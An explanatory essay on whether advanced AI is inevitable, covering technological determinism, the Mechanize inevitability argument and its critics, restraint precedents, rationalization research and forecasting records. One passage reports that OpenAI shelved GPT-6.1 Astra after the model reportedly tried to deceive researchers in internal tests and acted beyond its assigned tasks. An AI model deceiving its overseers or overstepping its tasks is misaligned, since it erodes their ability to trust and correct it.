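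Studying longer exposure is possible but expensive. In September 2020 the political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla paid regular viewers of Fox News, a conservative American channel, to watch its rival CNN for several hours a week. After a month these viewers differed from other Fox viewers in their beliefs about current events and in some of their political attitudes. Much of the difference between the two channels was in which events they covered, so this was again an effect of content more than of wording. When the payments stopped, most viewers went back to Fox, and two months later the differences had largely faded.

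## What "inevitable" means and whether advanced AI is

One thing people have heard about AI for years is that nobody can stop it. An inevitability claim is a statement that some AI development will happen whatever anyone now decides. Whether it is true depends on which development the speaker means, and people use the word "inevitable" for at least six different claims:

- Someone will build advanced AI eventually.
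- Someone will build it soon.
- It will take its present form, with a few companies training very large models in data centres.
- Everyone will have to use it.
- It will affect society in the same way whatever people choose.
- Nothing anyone does now makes any difference.

A person can accept that someone will eventually build advanced AI and still reject every other claim on the list. Suppose the major governments agree in 2028 to limit the largest training runs, and the agreement lasts until 2055. A company then builds advanced AI using a design that nobody had thought of in 2026. Hospitals and tax offices use it, but a carpenter can run a business without it. One country taxes the profits and pays every citizen an income, while its neighbour lets a few families keep the money. This future may be unlikely, but it is consistent, and the only claim that comes true is that advanced AI eventually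 arrives.

The word "eventually" also means that claim can't be proved wrong, no matter how much time passes. A doctor can truthfully tell every patient that death is inevitable, but the patient will still want to know when and from what, and won't stop treatment because of it.

People often hold some of these claims and reject others. Askell and colleagues' case for safety-focused laboratories assumes that someone will build powerful AI and that it matters who does. Yudkowsky and Soares take nearly the opposite position, that it hardly matters who builds superintelligence but governments can still prevent anyone from building it. *Resisting Deterministic Thinking* sums up determinism as "if x, then y", and the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book has that form.

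### Kinds of technological determinism

In 1994 the political scientist Bruce Bimber distinguished three kinds of technological determinism. On a nomological account, technology changes society in predictable, law-like ways. On a normative account, technology only seems to run by itself, because people have come to judge it only by efficiency and profit. On an unintended-consequences account, nobody is in control because nobody can foresee what a new technology will do.

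Only the nomological account gives much support to the claim that nothing anyone does matters. The normative account describes a habit, which a society could break. If the unintended-consequences account is right, people who say they know how AI will turn out are probably mistaken, whether they are hopeful or gloomy.

In *Technological Determinism and Permissionless Innovation as Technocratic Governing Mentalities*, Dotson (2015) doubts that any serious scholar holds the nomological view. Critics often accuse Jacques Ellul and Langdon Winner of it, but Dotson reads both as describing societies that had left their decisions to innovators, experts and markets. Dotson also discusses the belief that people ought to build whatever they can. If that were a law, people would have built every feasible and affordable invention, but many promising technologies failed.

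Sally Wyatt, who studies technology and society, calls one kind of technological determinism "justificatory" because people use it to defend particular decisions. A manager who has chosen to close an office might tell the staff that AI made the closure unavoidable. Whether the manager believes this or just finds it convenient, the staff will find the decision harder to dispute.

Allan Dafoe, who leads work on frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, wrote his doctoral thesis on technological determinism. In a February 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organization, he said that scholars who study inventions up close tend to conclude that people chose them, while scholars who study centuries of change tend to conclude that people had little choice. As an analogy, he imagined scientists who know that wind and thrown stones make waves and so dismiss a colleague's claim that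 the moon moves the sea. Wind, stones and the moon all move water, but the moon's effect is visible only on a large scale.

Dafoe explains the large patterns by competition. In his view, a new technology only opens a door, and "it's military–economic competition that forces us through". A group can ignore a useful invention at first, but if a rival adopts it and grows stronger, the group must eventually copy the rival or lose resources to it. This determinism is much more plausible than the nomological kind because it includes a mechanism. It also implies that people have more choice where competition is weaker.

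### The argument that the future is already written

The founders of Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy, have made the strongest recent case for inevitability. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, compare humanity to a stream flowing into a valley. People can put barriers in its way, but it will still reach the valley floor. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

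1. Once the earlier inventions it depends on exist, somebody soon makes the next one.
2. If a technology gives its users a quick and overwhelming advantage, competition punishes those who abstain, so efforts to prevent it fail.
3. AI that fully replaces workers would give such an advantage, and AI that merely assists them would not.
4. So somebody will build AI that fully replaces workers, and people can affect only when.

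#### Simultaneous inventions

Inventors who have never met often make the same invention at nearly the same time. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France each discovered the modern way of smelting aluminium in 1886. Frank Whittle and Hans von Ohain each ran a jet engine in the spring of 1937. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. *Convergence* (Kelly, 2010) uses cases like these to argue that if history could start again, people would make much the same inventions in much the same order.

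Barnett and colleagues add that civilizations with no contact also converged. The Aztecs and the Spanish both had irrigation, currency, bureaucracies and cities laid out in grids.

Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, a reply for the Cosmos Institute, points out that the Aztecs put wheels on toys but did not use them for transport, and that the Incas used llamas to carry goods but not to pull carts. Greek craftsmen built a geared astronomical computer in the second century BC, and nobody made anything as complex again until about the fourteenth century AD. These examples show that people do not always invent something soon after they have what they need to make it. But they are less reassuring about AI, because thousands of well-paid researchers are looking for the next advance.

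Lists of simultaneous inventions also leave out machines that many people could have built but nobody did, since there are no patents to count. The listed cases show that no single inventor was indispensable, but not that people collectively couldn't have prevented the inventions. If Hall had never worked on aluminium, Héroult would still have smelted it. But nobody was trying to stop either of them, so their case can't show what a ban would have done.

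The cost of computing is better evidence that someone will build advanced AI eventually. Barnett and colleagues estimate that the computing power needed to train a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022. Dafoe likewise thinks AI breakthroughs have a natural window. Computing costs too much before the window opens, and long afterwards it is so cheap that some doctoral student would stumble on the idea.

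Suppose a dangerous training run costs $100 million today and the cost halves every year. After ten years it would cost about $98,000, and a ban would have to restrain anyone who could afford an expensive car, instead of the few dozen organizations it had to restrain at first.

Drago thinks individual choices have mattered much more. Google published the design behind modern language models instead of keeping it secret, donors gave OpenAI money without expecting a return, and OpenAI released ChatGPT although most of its staff doubted it would succeed. Drago believes these decisions brought general AI decades closer. If so, people have a great deal of control over when it arrives, whereas Dafoe's reasoning suggests they can change the date by only a few years, and no experiment can settle which view is right.

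#### Competition

Dafoe's main example of competition is Japan. Under the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled for about 250 years, the country largely turned away from firearms and the outside world. Some gunsmiths kept working under licence, so Dafoe overstates this when he says the Japanese forgot how to make guns, but Japan did fall far behind. In 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry of the US Navy arrived with steamships and cannon to demand trade. Within fifteen years the shogun's government had fallen, and its successors set out to learn everything they could about Western industry.

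Dafoe concludes that Japan's choice lasted only as long as stronger countries left it alone. Milner and Solstad similarly argue in *Technological Change and the International System* that countries adopt new technology faster when they face more international competition, because leaders fear attack or coercion.

Japan's isolation eventually ended, but it lasted more than two centuries. If governments could delay advanced AI for a tenth as long, it would not arrive until the late 2040s, and researchers would have twenty more years to learn how to control it.

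Competition also pushes a country towards a technology only if its leaders expect to benefit from winning. Navies could control their steamships. But if Yudkowsky and Soares are right, the people of a country that won the race to superintelligence would die along with the loser's, and rivals who understood this would want to stop the race. They might fail despite this shared interest, because each would have to trust the other to stop or find a way to check that it had. So the argument from competition depends on governments believing that they could control what they build.

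#### Economic incentives

AI seems to offer more than most technologies that people have restricted. In an earlier interview, 80,000 Hours' *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world*, Dafoe said nuclear energy was useful but never crucial, while AI could transform every part of the economy. Barnett and colleagues use house cleaning to explain why they expect full automation. A vacuum cleaner helps a person clean faster, but that person still has to be in the room. A factory could build a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms at once, with no human cleaners.

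Drago replies that people can build competitive alternatives to a harmful technology. Wind and solar power once cost far more than coal, and governments and investors supported them until they could compete. Drago wants similar support for AI that keeps people in work. But solar electricity is as good as electricity from coal, whereas a cleaner with better tools still has to compete with robots that may do the whole job for less. The comparison works better where customers want a person or the law requires one.

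Drago also argues that individual researchers' choices matter because so few people can advance the best AI systems, and mentions one who turned down a billion-dollar offer from Meta. This argument was stronger before AI took over so much of the research. If METR is right that AI accounts for most of the recent speed-up at Anthropic, companies may soon depend less on any one researcher.

Drago's best objection is that Barnett and colleagues have made their claim impossible to refute. They explain away nuclear power, which many countries have restricted, by saying there were good substitutes, and human cloning by saying its advantages would take decades to appear. Any technology that people give up can then count as one that didn't offer enough. Barnett and colleagues could answer by naming beforehand an advantage so large that no government would forgo it. Since they accept that restrictions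 can cause delay, they would also need to say beforehand how long a delay would prove them wrong.

Barnett and colleagues concede a lot when they accept that people can delay a technology, because they care about timing. They want full automation sooner, partly for the medical cures it could bring, and they end their essay by advertising for software engineers. Drago finds it odd to recruit people for something inevitable, but someone who is sure that a bakery will open on the corner may still hurry to be the one who opens it. The recruiting does mean that Barnett and colleagues see speeding up AI as a choice, and other people can choose to slow it down.

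Even readers who accept much of the argument may reject its optimistic conclusion. Keller, in *Water Above the Ocean*, believes that how a society produces things largely determines what it is like, but complains that Barnett and colleagues list attractive possibilities without arguing that they will happen. This is another example of the good-outcome assumption. Norway and Equatorial Guinea used their oil money very differently, which suggests that politics shapes a society more than Keller implies.

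### Ten developers who might hold back

Competition makes restraint difficult even when most developers favour it. Suppose ten developers could build a dangerous system, and each independently holds back with a probability of 80%. The probability that all ten hold back is

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107,

or about 11%. There is then an 89% chance that at least one goes ahead, although each of them will probably refrain. For a 90% chance that all ten hold back, each would have to be about 99% reliable.

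This calculation assumes that the developers decide independently, and an enforced agreement would change that. Suppose governments send inspectors to every large data centre. Either the agreement works and all ten developers comply, or it collapses and all ten go ahead. If the agreement has an 80% chance of working, each developer has an 80% chance of holding back, as before. But the probability that all ten hold back rises from 11% to 80%, because their decisions now all depend on whether the agreement works.

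A real agreement would be less tidy. Suppose there is a 60% chance that governments reach one, that each developer then complies with a probability of 99%, and that without an agreement the figure stays at 80%. The probability that everyone holds back is

0.6 × 0.99¹⁰ + 0.4 × 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.59.

Governments could also reduce the number of developers that need watching, for example by controlling the sale of advanced chips. With three developers instead of ten, each 80% likely to hold back without an agreement, the probability that all of them do is 51%. But developers who expect a rival to go ahead have less reason to wait, so 80% may be too high.

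Developers also have to hold back year after year. If an agreement to hold back has a 5% chance of failing each year, it has about a 36% chance of lasting twenty years, and if the risk never changes, it will almost certainly fail eventually. Someone might call advanced AI inevitable in this sense. But if the risk started at 5% and halved every year as inspectors gained experience, the agreement would have about a 90% chance of never failing. Cheaper computing would push the risk up again by letting more people cheat.

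AI might itself make agreements easier to reach. Dafoe suggests that two parties could put AI negotiators in a sealed system that reveals only whether they reached a deal and, if so, its terms. Each side could then give its negotiator secrets it would never tell a rival. Nobody knows whether governments would trust such a system, but anyone who predicts that they can never cooperate on AI has to assume that they will get no better at cooperating.

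### Technologies that people held back

The past offers some evidence about when restraint works. The table compares five technologies that governments or scientists have restricted with advanced AI.

| Technology | Profit | Military value | Ease of detection | Substitutes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Distant in 1974, later large | Possible use in weapons | Low, though scientists published openly | Other experiments | A short pause, then work under safety rules |
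| Human reproductive cloning | Small | None for decades | Moderate | Other fertility treatments | No confirmed birth |
| Supersonic airliners | Poor | Small | Very high | Ordinary jets | A few in service until 2003 |
| Blinding lasers | Small | Moderate | High in use, low in storage | Other weapons | A ban before wide use |
| Nuclear weapons | None from ordinary customers | Enormous | High for tests and large plants | Protection by an ally | Nine states have them |
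| Advanced AI | Potentially enormous | Potentially enormous | High for large data centres, low for copied software | Weaker AI for some tasks | Undecided |

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and other leading scientists asked researchers to put off certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, because they feared creating dangerous microbes. Researchers largely complied. In February 1975 a conference at Asilomar in California replaced the pause with rules that required stricter precautions for riskier experiments. By 1982 companies could sell human insulin made by bacteria.

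The pause changed how people developed the technology but had little effect on when they developed it. It also worked within a fairly small community that published its results and relied heavily on public grants. AI developers keep much of their research secret and have investors who expect a return.

Human cloning has stayed off limits for much longer. After scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, in 1997, dozens of countries banned reproductive cloning in humans. Scientists in China produced cloned monkeys in 2018, so biology alone probably doesn't explain why nobody has confirmed the birth of a cloned person. Barnett and colleagues call this an apparent counterexample, but argue that a country would wait decades for any benefit. They have a point, since even a clone of a brilliant physicist would begin as a baby, whereas a company can profit from a better AI model within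 days.

Supersonic airliners failed largely because they were a bad business. The US Congress stopped funding an American one in 1971, and regulators banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973 because of the noise. Air France and British Airways flew Concorde from 1976 until 2003, but it burned a lot of fuel, and only fourteen entered airline service. Air forces, which had stronger reasons to fly fast, kept their supersonic fighters. In June 2025 President Trump ordered regulators to lift the overland ban, so even a fifty-year-old restriction can end. The case would be a good guide to AI only if AI cost more to run than customers would pay.

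Governments banned lasers designed to blind people permanently in October 1995, before any army had used them widely. Armies gave up little, because they had other weapons and could keep lasers for aiming and measuring distance. The ban is a more useful precedent for particular military uses of AI than for AI as a whole. According to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, again called in November for urgent negotiations on a binding treaty about lethal autonomous weapons. That treaty would be harder to agree on than the laser ban because, as he also said, today's wars have become proving grounds for AI-enabled targeting.

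Barnett and colleagues consider nuclear weapons the true test, because no other weapon can replace them. Several countries built them despite international efforts to prevent it. But in 1963 President Kennedy feared that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have them in the 1970s, and more than sixty years later only nine do. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them. Many countries that could have built bombs relied on an ally's instead, signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted inspections. An enormous military advantage therefore did not force every country to acquire the technology.

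How reassuring this is depends on what makes AI dangerous. Limiting AI to nine developers would be a considerable success if the main danger is misuse by many governments and criminals, but a failure if a single uncontrolled superintelligence could kill everyone. Nuclear weapons also earn nothing from ordinary customers, whereas a data centre used to train a dangerous model could be used for the rest of the year to run commercial AI services.

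Barnett and colleagues also describe restrictions that failed. Catholic monarchies censored printing but couldn't contain Protestantism, Britain banned the export of industrial machinery but smugglers took the designs abroad, and in the 1990s the United States tried to limit strong encryption, which spread over the internet. In the last two cases, the essential information was easy to copy. A finished AI model is too, so a ban on using one that is already public would probably fail in the same way. But training a new frontier model still takes many advanced chips and a lot of electricity, which governments can find much more easily.

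AI has more commercial and military value than the technologies that people have given up most completely. Like nuclear weapons, though, it depends on large facilities and scarce materials, at least while training is so expensive. The historical cases suggest that a permanent worldwide ban would be difficult, but that a delay, or a limit on who builds the most powerful systems, would be more feasible.

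### Pace and arrival in 2026

In September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Ray (2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*) reported that it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. Gangwar (2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*) wrote that the model had tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers in internal tests and had acted beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October and expected it to be much better at working without human help.

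OpenAI was under heavy pressure to release new models, and had launched three others that month, when it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The decision is therefore good evidence that competition does not force a company to release everything it builds. It is much weaker evidence that anyone can prevent advanced AI, because OpenAI had already built the model and released a later one, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November, about seven weeks after the cancellation.

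OpenAI also had commercial reasons to hold the model back, since an assistant that lies and exceeds its instructions is a poor product. Dafoe points out that customers want AI assistants that do as they are told, so companies would invest in some safety work even if they cared only about sales. A harder test would be a model that customers would love and that only the company's safety staff considered dangerous.

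Guterres wants decisions like this to depend less on each company. On 23 November, at an AI safety summit in Barbados, he urged countries to spend no more than a year developing a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he also asked for independent ways to evaluate powerful systems and more openness about serious incidents and near misses. The next day he told the Security Council that people trust aviation, medicine and nuclear energy because society held their makers accountable.

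In all three of those industries, governments regulate how companies operate but leave the technology available. Guterres's proposals would do much the same for AI, so he could make them while believing that someone will eventually build advanced AI. But they would make little sense if he thought nothing anyone does matters.

So far he has only made a request, and it may come to nothing. To limit the ten developers, governments would still have to agree on rules, find a way to check compliance and punish anyone who broke them. Independent evaluation would help check compliance, but it wouldn't give anyone the power to stop a developer who failed. Participants at the Barbados summit called for an international initiative to keep the most advanced models under human control, but they did not treat that as a reason for their own countries to go without AI. They also wanted more AI in poorer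 countries and proposed shared regional pools of AI chips.

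## How believing in inevitability affects judgement

Believing that nobody can stop advanced AI may change how people judge it, whether or not the belief is true and whichever sense of "inevitable" they have in mind. They may mind it less, stop looking for alternatives, or mistake a detailed story for a forecast. People who dismiss the belief as a sales pitch also make mistakes, and many of them have recently underestimated AI badly.

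### Sour grapes and sweet lemons

People rationalize an outcome when they come to like it, or mind it less, because they believe nobody can avoid it. Psychologists call this a "sweet lemon" when the outcome is unwelcome but likely. The fox in Aesop's fable does the reverse when it decides that the grapes it can't reach are sour.

Surveys have long shown that people tend to rate events they consider likely as desirable, with correlations of about 0.4 to 0.5. But these correlations don't show which judgement influences the other. Someone who thinks AGI is close and wonderful may expect it soon because they want it, or may want it because they expect it soon. The same uncertainty applies to someone who thinks it is distant and dreadful. To tell these explanations apart, researchers have to change how likely an event seems and see whether its appeal changes too.

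For *Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo* (2002), Kay, Jimenez and Jost gave a short survey to 288 people at an airport, a shopping mall and Stanford University in the week before the American presidential election of November 2000. The survey began with a prediction from supposed experts, which ranged across versions from a 51%–43% win for Al Gore to a win by the same margin for George W. Bush. Participants then rated how desirable each presidency would be.

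Republicans found a Gore presidency more desirable as it seemed more likely, and Democrats found it less desirable as his chances fell. Democrats also warmed slightly to Bush as his chances rose, though this result was only marginally significant. Independents and undecided voters, who presumably cared less about who won, showed no such pattern.

A predicted vote share also shows people which candidate is popular, so some participants may have been following popular opinion. Kay and colleagues therefore ran a second study about tuition fees, which the university's trustees set without a vote. They told 203 Stanford students that there was a 20%, 50% or 80% chance of a change in fees, which could be an increase or a decrease, and very large or very small. The likelier a large change seemed, the more desirable students rated it, even when it was an increase. They still preferred decreases at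 every likelihood, so they minded a likely increase less but did not come to want one. The likelihood of a small change had no such effect. Only about 17 students read each of the 12 versions of the text, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

### Certain and nearly certain restrictions

Psychologists have found that people want a thing more when someone tries to take it away, a response called reactance. In *Reactance Versus Rationalization* (2012), Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons proposed that people rationalize a restriction if it is certain and resist it if it might still fail.

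Researchers told 76 students that experts favoured lower speed limits in cities. Some students then read that the government would definitely lower the limits. Others read that it would do so if most officials voted in favour, which they probably would. Compared with students who read nothing about a law, those told the change was certain liked lower limits more, and those told it was probable liked them less. Both effects came from students who drove often.

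A law that is certain to take effect might also seem like a good law, since nobody appears to oppose it. To rule out this explanation, Laurin and colleagues told 258 Americans about a ban on using a phone while driving, either in the United States or in India. Certainty would suggest that the ban was sensible in either country, but only people who read that an American ban was certain played down the importance of using a phone at the wheel. Those who read that the American ban was merely probable attached more importance to using a phone while driving, whether officials had a "quite small" or a "reasonable" chance of rejecting the ban.

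Acceptance in these experiments seems to depend on the last few percentage points of certainty. That is somewhat at odds with the tuition study, in which students became more accepting as the probability rose from 20% to 80%. Perhaps people resist being told what to do until resistance is pointless, but adjust gradually to losing money. If so, employees who hear that their firm will *probably* make them use an AI assistant may object more than employees who hear that it certainly will. A manager who wants to avoid objections would then have a reason to leave out the "probably".

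People also accept restrictions more easily when they don't think about them. In *Response to restrictive policies*, Laurin, Kay and colleagues (2013) found that participants responded favourably to a restrictive policy if nobody drew their attention to the restriction or if they had too much else on their minds.

Laurin's later paper *Inaugurating Rationalization* reports three field studies of what happens when an expected change takes effect. She surveyed 29 San Franciscans before a ban on selling plastic water bottles and 50 after it, and the later group liked the ban more, according to Pacific Standard's *How the Intolerable Becomes Acceptable*. She also surveyed smokers in Ontario around the start of a ban on smoking in parks and on restaurant patios. The Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect* reports that smokers questioned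 after the ban began said they had done less of their past smoking in those places than they had claimed in an earlier survey. Smokers questioned just before it began did not change their answers.

Laurin's largest study followed 621 Americans before and after Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2017. Afterwards, nearly twice as many had become more positive about his presidency as had become more negative, and the shift appeared even among people who thought he had performed badly at the ceremony. The study couldn't be a randomised experiment, so publicity or goodwill towards a new president may explain part of the change.

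Laurin concludes that polls taken before a policy starts will overestimate how much opposition remains afterwards. Parents might be hostile to a school's plan for AI tutors in June and content with the tutors in October. If students had learned nothing from the tutors by then, the parents' new opinion would be poor evidence that the tutors work.

### Whether people rationalize AI

None of these experiments was about AI, and attempts to repeat other experiments related to the theory behind them have failed. FORRT, a network that promotes open research, keeps a register of attempts to repeat psychological studies. The election and tuition studies appeared in *Personality and Social Psychology Bulletin*, but FORRT's page for that journal, which lists 24 studies, does not include their paper. FORRT's page *Loving Those Who Justify Inequality* records two failed replications, and no successful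 ones, of a related finding on how people defend the social system they live in. *When replication fails* (Sleegers et al., 2024) discusses the largest multi-laboratory attempt to repeat a classic experiment on cognitive dissonance, in which people who argue against their own views are supposed to change them. That attempt also failed. These failures weaken the theory but don't refute Kay and colleagues, because the experiments differ from waiting for an election result.

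People can evidently think AI is unstoppable and still detest it. If believing something was inevitable made people like it much more, the American public should by now be fond of AI, but the Pew and Annenberg surveys found many more pessimists than optimists. Live Science's *'There's no shoving that genie back in the bottle'* reports a poll in which 46% of 1,787 readers wanted to stop AI development immediately, while most of those who left comments thought it was already too late even to delay it. Anyone could answer the poll, and the commenters may not be typical of the voters.

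People who detest AI and think it inevitable might detest it even more if they thought it could be stopped, but researchers could only find out through an experiment. They could tell one random group that advanced AI has a 20% chance of arriving by 2035, tell another that the chance is 80%, and ask both how desirable it would be. Menon and Zhang's experiment with arrival dates measured views on policy, not how desirable people thought AI would be.

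Going by the election study, rationalization is likely to be strongest among people with a lot at stake, such as a researcher who fears advanced AI but expects somebody to build it anyway. To check for this, the researcher could rate how good or bad each outcome would be before looking at any forecast, then rate them again a year later and compare.

Minding something less can be reasonable. A retired teacher with no influence over AI may sleep better for having made peace with it, and nobody is worse off. The same acceptance is more harmful in a minister who could still change the rules.

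### When managers read that bias is unavoidable

Believing that something is unavoidable can also turn people against a technology. In *The Managerial Effects of Algorithmic Fairness Activism* (2020), Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and Matz asked about 500 American adults with management experience to decide whether a firm should adopt an algorithm. Each person judged two cases, one about hiring at a technology company and one about lending at a bank. In the hiring case, 71% of the people the algorithm recommended for technical jobs were men.

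Before the second case, a third of the participants read an op-ed from *Fortune* arguing that nobody can fully rid AI of bias. Another third read one from *Harvard Business Review* arguing that algorithms can still be less biased than people, and the rest read neither. Participants then rated how strongly they recommended the algorithm, made a yes-or-no choice, and estimated the risk of lawsuits and bad publicity.

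Reading the *Fortune* op-ed lowered recommendations by 0.28 standard deviations compared with reading nothing, but had no statistically significant effect on the yes-or-no choice. The paper's summary, that such arguments "lead managers to abandon AI", is therefore too strong. The *Harvard Business Review* op-ed did make people significantly more likely to choose the algorithm. Because these were real articles that differed in many ways, the experiment can't show how much of either effect came from the word "unavoidable" or anything like it.

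Cowgill and colleagues call the *Fortune* argument "AI fatalism", but its readers seem to have become warier of the algorithm without concluding that nobody could improve it. When they imagined engineers working on the bias for six months, their recommendations rose about as much as those of people who had read no op-ed.

Some participants also learned that the existing human decisions were more unbalanced than the software's. That information raised recommendations by 0.65 standard deviations, more than twice the effect of the *Fortune* op-ed. Others had to click to see the comparison, and in some of the analyses those who had read the op-ed were less likely to do so. If that result is sound, believing that a flaw is unavoidable can stop people from asking whether the alternative is worse.

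The experiment was about bias, so its results may not apply to the belief that AI itself is inevitable. Managers who thought that any algorithm would be biased could still refuse to use one, and their recommendations shifted toward refusal. People who think AI is unavoidable may not see refusal as an option, so they might accept it or become passive instead.

### Hindsight and vivid scenarios

Old technologies tend to look inevitable because people know which ones succeeded. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff asked people to read about an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and estimate the chances of four possible outcomes. People who were not told the result gave a British victory about a 34% chance on average. Others were told that the British had won and asked to judge from the same passage how likely each outcome had been. They gave a British victory about a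 57% chance. Another group, told that the Gurkhas had won, likewise overrated the chance of a Gurkha victory.

Few people now remember that petrol cars had rivals. Of the roughly 4,200 cars that American factories built in 1900, fewer than a quarter ran on petrol, and the rest used steam or electricity. A buyer that year could sensibly have bet on any of the three. Petrol's win might still have been likely, even if it was hard to predict at the time. But a person who remembers only the winner will overestimate how easily anyone could have predicted it, and may be too sure about which kind of AI will win next.

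Detail can make a future event seem more likely. In 1982 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters to estimate the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in the next year. They asked another group to estimate the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would then suspend relations. The second group's estimate was more than three times as high, although the combination can't be more likely than the suspension alone.

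Suppose a scenario about AI has five steps:

1. AI agents do nearly all of a company's programming.
2. They take over its research as well.
3. Progress then speeds up several times over.
4. The government does not intervene.
5. The company has a superintelligence by the end of 2029.

If each step has an 80% chance of following from the ones before it, the chance that all five happen is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33.

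A reader who finds every step convincing could easily conclude that the whole story will probably happen, but there is a 67% chance that it won't.

The same arithmetic can make almost anything look unlikely, because a sceptic can always add steps and may forget that each success makes the next one more probable. If agents have already taken over a company's research, a speed-up might have a 95% chance rather than 80%. With 95% at each of the five steps, the whole story has a 77% chance. A detailed scenario can also be unlikely even though its ending is likely, because there may be other ways to reach that ending, for example if the government intervenes and builds the system itself. If the five-step story has a 33% chance, as it does with 80% at each step, and there is a 40% chance of superintelligence by 2029 even if the story fails, the total chance is 0.33 + 0.67 × 0.4, or about 60%.

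A detailed scenario can also be checked against events. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own scenario and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace they had described. By July 2026 they put it at about 75%. At that rate, a change that the scenario fits into twelve months takes sixteen. *AI 2027* predicted faster progress than occurred, but dismissing it as science fiction would have been further from the truth.

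### Forecasters who expected too little

Most forecasters underestimated recent AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviewed 18 months of predictions, including his own. The general public and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred.

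| Subject | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | OpenAI announced a solution to a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026 |
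| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd was more optimistic about both tests than most other forecasters, but he had given AI only a 7% chance of solving a famous mathematical problem by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was among the few who correctly predicted that AI would do so, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy". Some people will no doubt soon claim that mathematics was always going to be easy for computers, but the December 2024 survey of researchers is good evidence against that kind of hindsight.

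Critics who call talk of rapid progress a sales story are often right about the motive, since company leaders need investors. That motive is a good reason to check the leaders' claims, but it doesn't make them false. Todd found that the leaders were somewhat too optimistic, but things they expected within six months generally happened within six to 18 months. A listener who tripled their time estimates would have done much better than one who ignored them.

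"Almost everyone" is a little too strong. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast in another survey was mostly about right. Those forecasters expected a best score of 40% on FrontierMath by the end of 2025, and the actual best was 40.7%, though they underestimated scores on a test of hacking skills by 20 percentage points. Todd's misses are also not independent, because the faster trend in AI since 2024 made many forecasts wrong together. And most forecasters correctly expected little effect on GDP and employment so far, which fits the ordinary-technology view.

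The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, has revised its forecasts several times this year. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo had moved his median date for AI that could replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) made only slight changes.

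After METR published its estimate of how fast Anthropic is improving its models, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that progress was already 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI's help. Even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%. All of them now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow development down. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outdo top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

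So large a revision in three months may look like panic, but a surprise of that size should change a forecaster's mind. Suppose someone gives an 80% chance to a slow model of AI progress and 20% to a fast one. The slow model put the chance of the observed speed-up at 4%, and the fast one put it at 40%. The chance that the fast model is right then becomes

(0.2 × 0.4) ÷ (0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.04) ≈ 0.71.

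Lifland and colleagues treat the speed-up as a fact in their calculation, but METR's estimate is uncertain. They wrote quickly and admit that their modelling may contain errors, although they doubt that these would change the main conclusion. Their new dates are a serious forecast that depends heavily on one report.

### How to state a forecast with its conditions

Lifland and colleagues also call for an urgent pause in frontier AI development. This is consistent with their forecast, which assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down. A newspaper that left out this assumption and shortened the forecast to "superhuman AI researchers will arrive in 2027" would turn a warning into a claim of inevitability.

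Forecasters can make the clause harder to lose by giving a probability for each case. In *if* questions of this kind, which Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, calls conditional forecasts, someone estimates how one event would affect the chances of another. A forecaster might write:

- If governments set no limit on the largest training runs, there is a 60% chance that AI will be able to replace a leading company's researchers by the end of 2028.
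- If the United States and China enforce a limit from the end of 2027, the chance is 20%.
- If METR's next two assessments find that AI is speeding up research by less than 1.3 times, the 60% falls to 40%.

Suppose the risk is 60% without a government limit and 20% with one. If there is a 25% chance of a limit, the overall risk is 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.2, or 50%. Someone who hears only "50%" can't tell that governments could cut the risk by two thirds by setting a limit.

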